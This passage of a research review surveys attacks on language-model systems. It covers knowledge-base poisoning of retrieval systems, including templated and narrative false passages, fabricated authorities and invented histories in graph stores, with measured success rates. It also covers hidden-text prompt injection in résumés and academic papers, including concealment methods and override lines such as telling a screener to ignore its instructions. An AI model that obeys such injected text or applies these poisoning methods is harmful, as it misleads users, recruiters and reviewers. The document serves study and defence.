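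*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced CorruptRAG, which has two variants. One uses a fixed template that labels the correct answer outdated and the target answer current. The other uses a language model to rewrite that template in more natural prose. AuthChain, from *One Shot Dominance* (2025) by Chang and colleagues, builds a chain of supporting evidence and attributes it to an authority. This fits Schuster and colleagues' finding that a source label alone can change which of two claims a model prefers.

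Lu and colleagues' ToxicRAG passages first state the accepted answer, then invent events that supposedly overturned it, and end with a list of institutions said to endorse the attacker's target answer. In one example, the passage says that old cast lists credited one actor with a film role, but that newly catalogued studio contracts show another actor played it. The attacker tests the passage on a language model and revises it up to twice if the model does not give the target answer. By default, the attacker requested at most 220 words and 15 authorities.

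The researchers tested all five attacks on four small open-weight models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, using 100 questions from each set and one passage per question. The table shows the range of success rates across the models, in per cent.

| Attack | NQ | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 30–46 | 22–46 | 34–43 |
| CorruptRAG, template | 47–58 | 39–49 | 28–45 |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | 73–77 | 55–63 | 58–62 |
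| AuthChain | 80–83 | 67–70 | 53–61 |
| ToxicRAG | 86–91 | 74–80 | 61–63 |

On MS-MARCO, ToxicRAG and PoisonedRAG failed for different reasons. In the ToxicRAG run, the search returned a planted passage for only 66% of questions, but the attack succeeded for 61% to 63% of all questions. If success requires retrieval, the models adopted the false answer in at least 92% of the cases where they received a planted passage. ToxicRAG's long narrative was harder for the search to find than PoisonedRAG's passage, which opens with the question, but it was far more persuasive once found.

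Some PoisonedRAG attacks failed because the planted passages incidentally mentioned the correct answer. The model then gave that answer even though every passage in the prompt was planted. ToxicRAG also names the correct answer, but gives a reason to reject it. DenialRAG takes a similar approach, openly attacking the correct answer.

ToxicRAG's lead over AuthChain is less certain than it appears in the table. With LLaMA-3 8B, one of the models tested, ToxicRAG scored 88% on NQ in the main comparison but 71% in a later test of different retrievers, although Lu and colleagues report the same settings for both. That 17-point gap is larger than any of ToxicRAG's leads over the next best attack, which were at most 11 points. Each figure comes from a single run, and the attacks may not have been tested on the same 100 questions. The study does support the broader point that one well-written passage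 can do much better than one PoisonedRAG passage, though the PoisonedRAG passage was also far shorter.

A limit of one passage is also stricter than a limit of one document. In these experiments, the search treated each planted document as a single passage. A real system splits files into chunks, so an applicant who repeats a claim in every part of one résumé could come closer to the five-passage attack than to the one-passage attack.

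### Questions the attacker cannot predict

All the attacks so far target particular questions. According to Xu and colleagues, 31 of the 64 attack papers in their survey describe broader attacks, which either affect answers to questions the attacker doesn't know in advance or recover data through repeated queries.

An attacker can cover many questions by choosing a trigger, such as a name or phrase, and writing a passage that meets the retrieval condition whenever a question contains it. Phantom combines such a passage with a malicious command, so the effect does not depend on the user's exact question. AgentPoison applies the approach to agents, which use a language model to plan and carry out tasks. Many agents save records of past work and retrieve them later, so a planted record can affect a later plan or action as well as an answer.

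Other methods optimise passages for many likely questions. Xu and colleagues describe GASLITE as using the retriever's embeddings to make a passage rank highly for unseen questions about a chosen concept. UniC-RAG sorts many target questions into clusters and writes a small set of passages to serve them all. An applicant's task is easier, because recruiters ask about a limited range of subjects and the job advertisement lists many of them.

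Topic-FlipRAG tries to shift the opinions that a system expresses on a topic. Because this attack has no single target answer, its evaluation measures the change in stance over many questions. On the PROCON test set, it scored 0.49 with the model Qwen2.5 and 0.48 with Llama 3.1. These scores measure the shift in stance, not the share of questions on which the attack succeeded. Xu and colleagues warn that they cannot be ranked against the success rates of an attack like PoisonedRAG.

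An attacker can also try to stop the system from answering. Shafran and colleagues (2025) attack availability by planting documents that make the system refuse a legitimate question. The generation condition is arguably easier to meet here. Operators often tell a model to admit when the retrieved text does not contain the answer, as Zou and colleagues did in their prompt, so the attacker only has to trigger a response that the operator already allows. A refusal also looks less suspicious than a false statement. A recruiter who reads that the files hold no information on a candidate's licence may move on to the next candidate.

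### Stores organised as graphs

Some systems do not give the model retrieved passages verbatim. In GraphRAG, a language model reads the documents and extracts entities and the relations between them, such as a person, a company and the fact that the person leads the company. The system joins these into a graph, divides the graph into groups of closely linked entities called communities, and writes a summary of each community. A local search looks for individual entities and relations that match the question. A global search ranks communities by their summaries.

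This processing splits up PoisonedRAG's passage. The software can't extract a complete relation from the question at the start, and the false claim tends to end up in a small group with few links to the rest of the graph. *KEPo* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the attack on two GraphRAG question sets and on MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts. The attack's average success rate fell from 79.8% on ordinary RAG to 40.1% with GraphRAG's local search and 10.7% with its global search.

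KEPo (Knowledge Evolution Poison) attaches the falsehood to facts already in the graph. The attacker first asks the system the target question and notes the true answer, so KEPo, unlike PoisonedRAG, requires permission to query the system. The attacker's language model then writes a dated history that runs from an invented earlier state to the true fact, then through further invented events to the target answer. The true fact ties the passage to the right part of the graph, and the later date makes the false answer look like the current one.

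Chen and colleagues explain the advantage through conditional perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text Y is to a model that has already read X:

$$\text{C-PPL}(Y\mid X)=p(Y\mid X)^{-1/|Y|}$$

where |Y| is the number of tokens in Y. Suppose a false claim of 20 tokens has a probability of 10<sup>−20</sup> after the true fact. Its perplexity is 10. Now insert a 20-token story with a probability of 10<sup>−16</sup> that makes the claim almost certain to follow. The story and claim together have a perplexity of 10<sup>16/40</sup>, or about 2.5. Most of that drop comes from length, however, since spreading the original 10<sup>−20</sup> over 40 tokens would already give about 3.2. The derivation is therefore weak evidence that the story itself matters.

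KEPo succeeded in 72.2% of attempts with GraphRAG's local search and 31.7% with its global search, averaged over the three question sets. On LightRAG, a lighter graph design, removing both stretches of invented history from the planted text reduced success with the local search from 63.3% to 36.6% on a set of questions about stories. Some of that drop may have occurred because the text was shorter, since success rose with the length of the planted text up to about 100 words.

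A graph thus makes poisoning harder but doesn't prevent it, and the benefit varies. With global search on MuSiQue, KEPo reached only 10.3%, about the same as CorruptRAG. On ordinary RAG, KEPo did as well as PoisonedRAG, so an attacker who doesn't know how the store is organised loses little by using KEPo.

### How far the success rates carry

PoisonedRAG's 97% success rate on NQ applies after an attacker has inserted five passages into the knowledge base and someone has asked the question they target. It does not include the chance of inserting them. For Wikipedia, PoisonedRAG cites a 2023 estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of documents, but a company's knowledge base would need its own estimate.

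The attacker does not have to guess the exact wording of the question. Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase each target question in five ways and left the planted passages unchanged. The black-box attack's success rate fell from 97% to 87% on NQ, from 99% to 93% on HotpotQA and from 91% to 79% on MS-MARCO. The rephrased versions all asked for the same fact, so the experiment doesn't cover users who ask about something slightly different. It also doesn't cover open-ended questions, which the researchers left out because they are hard to score.

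Each set has 100 questions, so small differences mean little. If the questions were a random sample, 97 out of 100 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 92% to 99%. The range is about 80% to 93% for ToxicRAG's 88% on NQ with LLaMA-3 8B, and about 74% to 89% for AuthChain's 83%. The large gap between five planted passages and one is well outside these margins.

The scoring was also somewhat lenient. Zou and colleagues counted a success whenever the target answer appeared anywhere in the response, even in one that credited the music of *The Phantom of the Opera* to John Williams "in an alternate universe" and then named the real composer. The method also missed some true successes, such as "two" where the target was "2". When the researchers read the responses themselves, the black-box rate for GPT-4 on NQ fell from 97% to 92%, while the rate for PaLM 2 rose from 97% to 98%.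 The white-box rate for Vicuna 7B changed the most, from 96% to 88%. Lu and colleagues instead judged the answers with the same DeepSeek language model that had written and tested the planted passages.

Some successful attacks leave the user no worse off, because the system would have given a wrong answer anyway. In the main PoisonedRAG experiment, the system answered up to 30% of the NQ questions wrongly even without an attack. To correct for this, Chen and colleagues also calculated success rates using only the questions that their system had answered correctly before the attack. This lowered PoisonedRAG's average success rate on ordinary RAG only slightly, from 79.8% to 78.3%, but it lowered KEPo's on GraphRAG's local search from 72.2% to 63.1%.

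Most of the models tested are old or small. The original experiments stopped at GPT-4, and Lu and colleagues tested nothing above 8 billion parameters. The KEPo experiments included somewhat newer models from the Gemini, Claude 4 and Qwen3 families. With LightRAG's local search, the attack succeeded against these models 57% to 76% of the time, close to its success rate against the older Llama 3.1. This is modest evidence against the idea that better models will solve the problem, though it covers only one attack on one graph system. It also fits the DenialRAG paper's suggestion that newer models resist bare assertions more than explained corrections.

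ToxicRAG's reported hit rate of 100% on NQ is almost no evidence that its planted documents meet the retrieval condition. Lu and colleagues state that they counted a hit when the search returned any planted document, including one written for a different question. They also indexed only the honest passages linked to the sampled questions, which on NQ left 115 to 127 of them beside 100 planted documents. Planted text therefore made up 44% to 47% of the store, and about the same share of the five search results. A search that picked passages at random would have returned at least one planted document for about 95% of the questions. Documents written for other questions may also have taken places from honest passages, which could have raised the success rates. The MS-MARCO figures are more informative because that store held 9,139 honest passages.

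The 41% on HotpotQA with 50 retrieved passages came from a test with PaLM 2. Munir and colleagues found 87% for the same attack and question set in the test with GPT-3.5-turbo described earlier. Neither paper explains the difference, which may come from the model, the prompt or the unpoisoned passages that filled the other 45 places. To learn the rate for a particular system, an operator would have to plant passages in a copy of it and measure.

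## Hidden text and the gap between the page and the extracted text

PoisonedRAG's planted passages were readable to anyone who opened them. An attacker whose passage sits among millions of documents can accept the risk that someone will read it, but an applicant has to expect a recruiter to open the résumé. Barach (2026) writes in *ResumeShield* that text injected into a résumé must survive extraction, so that the model receives it, and stay invisible to a person looking at the page.

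### Two readings of one file

Both constraints can hold at once because software and people read the same file differently. Let T be the text that software extracts from a file, and V the text that a person can read on the rendered page. The hidden text H is whatever is in T but not in V:

$$H = T \setminus V$$

If a résumé shows 480 words on the page and the extractor returns those words plus 50 more, the 50 are hidden text. Text can also be visible on the page but missing from the extraction. For example, a simple extractor gets no words from a certificate pasted in as a picture. An honest applicant may lose some credit as a result, but nobody can use the missing text to influence the model.

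A PDF page is a sequence of drawing commands that set the font, size and colour, move to a position and paint a string of character codes. A viewer carries out all of these commands to produce the page. A text extractor mainly needs the codes, which it converts to letters, and the positions, which help it put words and lines in order, so changing the text's colour does not affect its output. In HTML, the words stand between tags, and style rules control whether and how the browser displays them. A parser that strips the tags without applying the rules keeps every word, including any that the browser would hide.

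Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers* illustrates the gap with a screen recording of a manuscript that contains white text. The text becomes visible when the cursor selects it, because selection changes the colour behind characters that were already on the page.

Whether a document contains hidden text depends on the software that processes it, because different software extracts different text. A system that gives the model images of the pages provides roughly what a person sees, so a white sentence on a white page doesn't reach the model. The same résumé can therefore pass hidden text to one employer's model but not to another's.

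Whether text counts as hidden also depends on how closely the reader looks. A recruiter could read tiny black letters by enlarging the page, if she knew they were there. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, studied résumés from the recruiting platform hireEZ and counted both invisible text and text that was difficult to perceive. A definition meant for recruiters has to assume normal viewing, since few of them enlarge every page to check for hidden text.

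### Families of concealment

Zhang and colleagues list the first four families in the table, and Barach's test set adds the last two.

| Family | How it works | When software returns the text |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | The characters match their background, or nearly match it | Whenever it extracts the page's text |
| Size | The font is one point or smaller, or has size zero in HTML | Whenever it extracts the page's text |
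| Position | The text lies beyond the edge of the page or behind another element | If it does not check what is in view |
| Layer | The text is on a PDF layer that the viewer does not display | If it ignores the layer's display setting |
| Metadata and comments | The text is in fields that describe the document, or in notes within the markup | If it reads those parts as well as the page |
| Invisible and look-alike characters | Zero-width characters stand between letters, or letters from another alphabet replace Latin ones | If it keeps the original character codes |

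These techniques take little skill. Zhang and colleagues note that an ordinary PDF editor or a colour command in the typesetting system LaTeX is enough for their four families. Applicants can also combine techniques, as in Barach's sample résumé, which has an instruction in white letters of size zero.

Metadata is the least certain route to the model, since an extractor that returns only the page's text omits it. *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (Mu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) included four positions for injected text in a candidate's profile: the metadata, the beginning and end of the "About" section, and the end of the résumé.

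Invisible and look-alike characters fit the definition poorly. If an applicant puts zero-width characters between the letters of "ignore", or swaps the Latin "o" for the Cyrillic letter that looks the same, a person still sees the word, but a program that searches for "ignore" may not find it. These tricks mostly hide text from filters, so an applicant who also wants to hide it from the recruiter needs another technique.

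### Hidden or visible, instruction or data

Text in a résumé may be visible to a human reader or hidden, and in either case it may or may not contain instructions for the model.

| | Instruction | Data |
|---|---|---|
| **Hidden** | A line in one-point type at the foot of the page tells the model to recommend the applicant | A white list of software tools that the applicant has never used follows the real skills |
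| **Visible** | A printed note at the end asks any AI screener to give the top score | The work history openly claims a forklift licence that the applicant does not hold |

Zhang and colleagues found real examples of both hidden instructions and hidden data. Most were data, including skills, certificates, descriptions of past jobs, and requirements copied word for word from job postings. They suggest this is because many screening systems first sort a résumé into fields such as skills and education, and an order to hire the applicant belongs in none of them. A hidden skill goes into the skills field, where a later matching step can count it.

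One of the nine techniques Barach tests is a visible instruction, which a recruiter could notice. It could still work where a model ranks the applications before anyone opens them, because a recruiter who sees only the ranking may never read the instruction.

Hidden text and embedded commands require different checks. Comparing the page with the extracted text can reveal a skills list in white type, which looks like any other skills list once extraction removes the formatting. Searching for commands can catch a visible note to the screener. Neither check would reveal a false claim to hold a forklift licence, which requires evidence from outside the file.

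Published categories sometimes combine the visibility of injected text with its type. Mu and colleagues classify attacks by what the attacker injects and where, which gives 16 combinations of four contents and four positions. But one of the four contents is "invisible keywords", which describes both visibility and type.

Grammar also doesn't reliably show whether text is an instruction. Zhang and colleagues classify "Approved to move to the next step" as instruction injection, although it gives no order and instead imitates a decision the screening system has already made. Barach's detector uses a more practical test, checking whether text addresses the evaluator instead of describing the candidate. By that test, the false approval counts as an instruction. A copied job requirement fits neither category neatly because it describes the job, but it works as data by adding matching words.

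### Hard cases

Text is visible when it contrasts with what lies directly behind it. White text is invisible on a white page but readable on a dark banner. Dark blue text might be unreadable on the same banner, even though it would stand out elsewhere on the page. A rule that treats all white text as hidden would flag many ordinary résumé headings and miss the dark blue text.

The definition should compare wording rather than individual characters, because otherwise it would misclassify scanned résumés. Scanning software often lays invisible recognised text over the image of a page so that people can search it. The image shows the same words, so T and V agree apart from recognition errors, and the file contains no hidden text under this definition.

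An image description for screen readers counts as hidden text if the extractor returns it, because a sighted person doesn't see it on the page. It also has a legitimate audience, since a blind recruiter may hear it read aloud. Removing all such descriptions would make documents less accessible, while trusting them all would give applicants an easy place to put instructions. A screening system therefore has to judge each description by its content, keeping one such as "Portrait of the applicant" and removing one that asks for a high score.

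Template leftovers are harder to judge. Zhang and colleagues found that decorative text in the background colour, watermark fragments from conversion tools, and unusual headers and footers triggered false alarms. The applicant may never have known this text was there, but it still meets the definition of hidden text, which doesn't depend on intent. The study's reviewers called a case malicious only if its content also looked like a deliberate attempt to manipulate screening. That test works for a stray watermark but less well for a list of skills left over from a template's sample résumé, which may look just like one an applicant hid on purpose.

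A visible false claim isn't hidden text, because the recruiter and the model read the same sentence. Barach excludes it from his threat model because he treats it as a question of truthfulness.

### Hidden prompts in academic papers

Peer review resembles résumé screening in that authors have a stake in the verdict on the PDF they submit, and some reviewers give that PDF to a language model. Nikkei Asia's *Positive review only* (July 2025) reported hidden prompts in 17 arXiv preprints that had not yet been formally peer reviewed. The lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries, and most of the papers were in computer science. The prompts were hidden in white text or very small type and contained one to three sentences of instructions, such as to give only a positive review.

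Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched for such phrases on July 7 and found 18 papers. Ten contained instructions to write a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The other three had a longer outline of strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention. Several papers shared identical wording, which Lin takes as a sign that authors copied the prompts from one another. According to TechSpot's *Researchers are hiding prompts in academic papers to manipulate AI peer review*, an Nvidia scientist had suggested the tactic on social media the previous November, and *Nature* also counted 18 affected preprints.

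Lin calls his count a lower bound. A search for known phrases misses other wording, and authors could have hidden a prompt in the confidential conference submission and removed it before posting the paper publicly. He found no cases on four other preprint servers or in published, peer-reviewed papers. His findings show that authors tried the method, but not whether any reviewer gave one of these papers to a model or whether any verdict changed.

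All 18 prompts were instructions, whereas most of the hidden text in résumés was data. The difference makes sense if the people who hid the prompts expected a reviewer to paste the whole paper into a chatbot, because that kind of review has no keyword filter for a hidden list to satisfy.

### Effects on AI-written reviews

*When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), like other experiments, compared AI reviews of papers with and without hidden prompts. It used 1,441 papers and a hidden prompt telling the reviewer to be positive and omit negatives. The average rating rose by about 0.35 points to 7.21, but the topics that the reviews listed as strengths and weaknesses barely changed. Prompts at the edges of the document had the strongest effect. With one such placement, 62.7% of the papers received a score of 8.

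The size of this increase may partly reflect how little room the ratings had to rise. *Publish to Perish* (2025) reports a test, repeated five times, in which GPT-4o reviewed two papers containing a hidden prompt with wording taken from the real preprints. Without the prompt, the papers already averaged ratings of 8.3 and 8. With the prompt, the model still listed weaknesses. The experiment therefore gave no evidence that the prompt worked, though two papers are too few to rule out a modest effect.

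Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, found that very simple injections raised acceptance to up to 100% in 1,000 AI reviews of papers from the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). But many of the models recommended acceptance more than 95% of the time even without an injection, so the attack could raise their acceptance rates by less than five percentage points.

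Lin cites a much larger effect from a 2024 experiment by Ye and colleagues, in which injected text raised the average score from 5.34 to 7.99. The larger gain could be partly explained by that experiment's lower starting score, or by its injected text, which instructed the model to highlight strengths and treat weaknesses as minor. In Lin's informal test, hidden prompts made no difference when the user explicitly asked for a negative review or critical comments. An author can't control what a reviewer asks for, so the same prompt may work with only some reviewers.

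Hidden text also has to reach the model. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) put tiny white text in the conclusions of papers that ICLR had rejected. One of the review systems usually cut papers off before the conclusion to save space, so the researchers added the text directly to that system's input. This tests how the model responds to the text, but a real author's text would usually have been cut. Even without the injection, the rejected papers scored above the borderline for acceptance. The researchers suggest that authors had improved the papers since the rejection and had posted only those they thought strong, so lenient models may not fully explain the high scores.

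All these experiments measure the verdict of an AI-written review. Acceptance usually depends on several reviews and a human decision, so a higher score in one review may not get a paper accepted.

### Hidden text as a trap for reviewers

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) used the same mechanism against reviewers in 2026. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, explain that some reviewers had agreed to use no language models at all, while others could use them to understand papers and polish their reviews. The organisers put hidden instructions in every submitted PDF, telling any model that read it to include two particular phrases in its review. They chose the two phrases for each paper at random from a list of 170,000. The number of possible pairs is

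$$\binom{170{,}000}{2}=\frac{170{,}000\times 169{,}999}{2}\approx 1.4\times 10^{10}$$

so any given pair had a chance of about one in 14 billion of being the one for a particular paper. That is not the same as the chance of a false accusation, which also depends on how often people write those phrases unprompted. The organisers separately calculated a probability of 0.0001 that they would wrongly flag even one review by someone who had agreed not to use a model. A person also checked every flagged review, in case the reviewer had merely mentioned the hidden text.

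The organisers identified 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had broken the agreement. They rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, belonging to 398 of these reviewers. The 398 were "reciprocal reviewers", people designated on a submission to review other papers. The other 108 were not reciprocal reviewers of active submissions. The first version of the announcement wrongly linked the 497 papers to all 506 reviewers, and the organisers corrected it on March 26.

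The real number of violations was probably higher. The trap was public knowledge for almost the whole review period, and a reviewer could avoid it by removing the hidden text or rewriting the model's answer. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the hidden instructions more than 80% of the time, though the rate may have depended on how they processed the PDF. Agarwal and colleagues think the method may have caught only the most careless reviewers, who uploaded the file and copied the answer.

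This is stronger evidence than the preprints that hidden text works outside the laboratory, because reviewers used tools of their own choosing and the hidden instructions left identifiable phrases in hundreds of reviews. But getting a model to include two harmless phrases is easier than getting it to praise a weak paper, so we can't infer from the trap's success how often authors could obtain a better verdict.

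ICML's trap is technically an indirect prompt injection, and it works without the knowledge of the person using the model, but those features alone don't make it an attack on reviewers. Some researchers who hid prompts in their papers have claimed the same purpose in their defense. A Waseda University professor told Nikkei Asia that the prompt was a check on "lazy reviewers" who used AI against the rules. Another author, in *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025) on the American Philosophical Association's blog, compared it to putting hot sauce in one's lunch to catch a colleague who steals it.

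The comparison is weak because hot sauce punishes the thief, while a demand for praise rewards the author. The prompt is also a poor way to detect model use, because an author who receives a favourable review can't tell whether a model followed the prompt or a person liked the paper. Lin argues that a genuine trap would use a neutral or obviously wrong instruction, such as one to review a different paper. ICML's two phrases meet that standard because they reveal the use of a model without improving the verdict.

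ICML had made this distinction in a 2025 statement that Willison (2025) reproduces. Under the statement, a hidden prompt is misconduct if the author intends it to obtain a favourable review, but acceptable if it is intended to detect the use of a model. According to the statement, the reviewer's violation doesn't excuse the author, just as offering a bribe is wrong even though reviewers must not take bribes. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* defines prompt injection more broadly, as inserting specially crafted text with the intention of manipulating language models. Read literally, this definition includes the organisers' trap, although the rule applies to authors.

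"Hidden text" and "prompt injection" therefore describe a mechanism, and calling a particular case an attack also requires a judgment about purpose and authority. Conference organisers may decide how reviewing works, but authors may not direct the evaluation of their own papers. Critics can accept this distinction and still object to the trap. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, argued that it treats reviewers as suspects and damages the trust that reviewing depends on. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, reported overwhelming support from researchers tired of pasted reviews. Both views appear in The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), which covers a similar trap used by NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference.

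Auer's experience there shows how hard it can be to tell from the file alone who added hidden text. He sometimes converts PDFs to Word, which made some hidden prompts visible. He assumed the first paper's authors had put the text there, so he flagged the paper and initially rejected it. He withdrew the flag after finding hidden prompts in a second paper and reading other researchers' discussion of them. Another researcher, Sara Atito of the University of Surrey, found the prompt in the conference's version of her own paper.

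ICML's rules let it reject all of an author's submissions for prompt injection, even if some co-authors did not know about it. The author who used the hot-sauce comparison added the prompt without consulting any co-authors. Such a strict rule can be fair only if the conference can show that the text came from the authors, for instance by comparing the reviewers' copy with the file the authors uploaded.

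## How many résumés contain hidden text

Applicants were hiding text in résumés, a trick called white fonting, before employers had language models to read them. Business Insider described it in 2024 as pasting large parts of a job advert into a résumé in small white type so that the employer's software finds the right keywords. Adweek's *Speaking of Gaming Job-Search Technology* compared it to the nonsense keywords that some websites put at the bottom of a page for search engines. According to Schneier on Security's *Hacking AI Resume Screening with Text in a White Font* (2023), the trick may not get anyone a job, since people eventually notice the missing skills. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Job seekers are using tricks like the ‘white font’ hack*, reported that applicants were reviving the years-old trick.

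Hidden instructions to chatbots became popular in 2025 as job hunters shared them on TikTok and Reddit, according to The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it*, a reprint of an October 2025 New York Times article. One recruiter noticed a line addressed to ChatGPT only because he had changed all the résumé's text to black. Another applicant hid more than 120 lines of code in the file data of a headshot. People Matters' *Job seekers are hiding AI prompts in resumes to influence hiring decisions* describes about 1,500 characters of white text in an application for a legal and compliance job.

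Akdemir and Levy (2025), in *Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI*, collected examples from real résumés at the job site Indeed. In every example, the applicant had used very small white type. Some applicants had put their instructions in the summary or skills section, so sorting a résumé into fields does not necessarily remove them.

### The hireEZ count

Zhang and colleagues measured how common hidden text is in two datasets of résumés from the recruiting platform hireEZ, 196,682 in total. Their detector looks for text a person could hardly see, then uses a language model to assess whether that text seems intended to manipulate screening.

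| Dataset | Period | Résumés | Flagged | Data injection among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant Match, from hireEZ's candidate-matching product | July 2024 to November 2025 | 83,277 | 993 (1.19%) | 90.5% |
| ATS, from several companies' applicant-tracking systems | July 2019 to December 2025 | 113,405 | 1,037 (0.91%) | 95.7% |

The detector flagged 2,030 résumés, or 1.03% of the total. Concealed lists of skills were the most common kind of data injection. Based on the percentages in the last column, about 139 résumés, or 0.07% of the total, contained instructions to a model. About 60% of the instruction injections combined several techniques, such as telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and then dictating a verdict, and about 28% were simple demands. A language model sorted the cases into these types, which adds some error to the split.

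News reports have conflated hidden text with hidden instructions. Duke University announced that at least 1% of the résumés contained hidden instructions, and Black Enterprise's *Job Seekers Use Hidden Resume Prompts To Outsmart AI Screeners* (2026) repeated the claim. By the study's own classification, that figure is almost fifteen times too high.

Zhang and colleagues found no machine-optimised attacks, in which a program tunes the injected text against a particular model. Such text often looks meaningless to people, but every injection they found was readable. Applicants usually cannot see or query an employer's system, which makes this tuning difficult. The detector, a language model, may also have missed some attacks because it misclassified meaningless strings as file-conversion errors.

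Applicants in different fields and with different levels of education hid text in their résumés. Technology workers accounted for the most cases, mainly because there were so many of them; their rate was close to average. In both datasets, people with master's degrees had slightly higher rates than people with bachelor's degrees. PhD holders had the lowest rate, at about 0.6%, but that figure is based on only seven cases in one dataset and five in the other.

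### Whether one per cent is a lower bound

Zhang and colleagues call their estimate a conservative lower bound. They checked the main detector against a second one that compares page images with the extracted text. Both detectors produced results for 62,029 of the Applicant Match résumés. The second detector mostly failed on unusually long files. Reviewers then examined résumés from each group by hand.

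| Result | Résumés | Reviewed | Confirmed as injections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors flagged it | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Only the main detector flagged it | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Only the second detector flagged it | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither flagged it | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

The main detector's precision is the share of its flags that are correct. Applying the reviewers' results to the first two groups gives

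$$\text{precision}=\frac{517\times 1.00+276\times 0.60}{517+276}=\frac{682.6}{793}\approx 86.1\%$$

About one flag in seven was therefore a false alarm. If the same precision holds for both full datasets, the 1.03% falls to 0.89%.

The uncorrected figure could still be a lower bound if the main detector's misses outnumbered its false alarms. In the résumés that both detectors processed, the main detector raised about 110 false alarms and missed 41 injections that the second one found. For the misses to equal or outnumber the false alarms, both detectors must have overlooked at least 69 more injections among the 61,151 résumés that neither flagged, or just 0.11% of them.

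The manual audit cannot settle whether they did. If one in 880 of those résumés contained an injection, a reviewer who checked 100 at random would still have about an 89% chance of finding none. The audit is also compatible with far more misses. The highest miss rate p that would produce no findings at least 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^{100}=0.05,\qquad p\approx 3\%$$

Three per cent of 61,151 résumés is about 1,800, more than twice the number of injections the two detectors found together. The true share in this group could therefore be as high as about 4%.

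The overlap between the detectors gives a rough estimate between these extremes. Of the 558 real injections that the second detector found, the main one had also flagged 517, or 92.7%. If the main detector caught the same share of all injections, the corrected 0.89% would rise to 0.96%. This assumes that the two detectors' errors are unrelated, which is probably false because both used GPT-5 and both look for a difference between the page and the text. Neither would likely find code in a headshot's file data, for example.

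The evidence therefore supports 0.89% as a lower bound better than 1.03%. Even the lower figure depends on a precision that nobody measured in the ATS dataset, where older files from other systems may produce more or fewer false alarms. The résumés left out of the comparison were also not quite typical, since the main detector flagged 0.94% of them, compared with 1.28% of those that both detectors processed.

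A confirmed injection doesn't prove that the applicant meant to cheat. Tianlong Chen, one of the researchers, told Duke University that some applicants may have used templates without knowing they contained hidden text.

### Rising numbers and a falling share

In the paper's results, the flagged share of Applicant Match résumés fell from about 1.5% to about 1.0% between July 2024 and November 2025. But the abstract says that prevalence has "increased noticeably" over the past one to two years, and Duke University's announcement says that the numbers rose sevenfold over the same months in which the flagged share fell.

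The sevenfold rise apparently refers to the number of flagged résumés, so it is compatible with a one-third fall in their share. Zhang and colleagues estimated each month's count by multiplying the flagged share of their sample by the total number of résumés the product received. If the share fell by a third while the count rose sevenfold, the total must have grown about 10.5 times. For example, 10,000 résumés at 1.5% contain 150 flagged files, while 105,000 at 1.0% contain 1,050. The count matters to a company that has to review every flagged file. The share is more useful to an applicant who wonders how many rivals are hiding text, because the count also rises when hireEZ's business grows.

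In the longer ATS series, the flagged share stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 to the end of 2023, rose to about 1.2% in both halves of 2024, and was back down to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. The abstract's claim fits the rise but not the later fall. The monthly Applicant Match figures are noisier because each month's sample has only about 50 to 75 flagged files, a share of 1.0% to 1.5%.

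Zhang and colleagues suggest that growing public awareness of prompt injection caused the jump, but that can explain only part of it. They classified about 45 résumés in the entire ATS dataset as instruction injection. If each half-year contributed a similar number of résumés, the higher rate in 2024 added nearly 90 flagged files, so at least half of the increase must have been hidden data. A more natural explanation for that half is the revival of white fonting, which Business Insider and Quiroz-Gutierrez both reported that year.

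The researchers suspect that the later decline occurred because applicants grew more cautious as employers became aware of the practice. It could also reflect a change in the mix of employers supplying résumés or a move to hiding places that the detector doesn't check. Hidden instructions may have become more common while hidden keywords declined, which would fit the news reports from 2025. Instructions appeared in about 0.11% of the Applicant Match résumés but only 0.04% of the older ATS collection. This is weak evidence, because the two datasets differ in source as well as date.

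### From 0.01% to 41%

Other companies have published very different figures. The New York Times article includes two, from the staffing firm ManpowerGroup and the hiring-software company Greenhouse. Greenhouse also surveyed job seekers for *An AI Trust Crisis* (2025), a press release about its annual hiring report. Augey, Levy and Akdemir (2026), at Indeed, estimated in *RAPIDS* how many résumés contained instructions to a model.

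| Source | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Augey and colleagues | At least about 0.01% | Indeed résumés with injected instructions |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1.03% | hireEZ résumés with hidden text that looked manipulative |
| Greenhouse's estimate, in The Star | 1% | Résumés with a "trick", first half of 2025 |
| ManpowerGroup's estimate, in The Star | About 10% | Résumés scanned with AI that contained hidden text |
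| Greenhouse's survey | 41% | US job seekers who said they had used hidden text |

Indeed's 0.01% should be compared with hireEZ's 0.07% for hidden instructions, not its 1.03% for all hidden text, which still leaves a sevenfold gap. Augey and colleagues call the Indeed figure a lower bound because it includes only injections that their monitoring caught, and the two companies also have different applicants. Even 0.01% is about 100 résumés in every million, which is a lot for a platform that processes millions a day.

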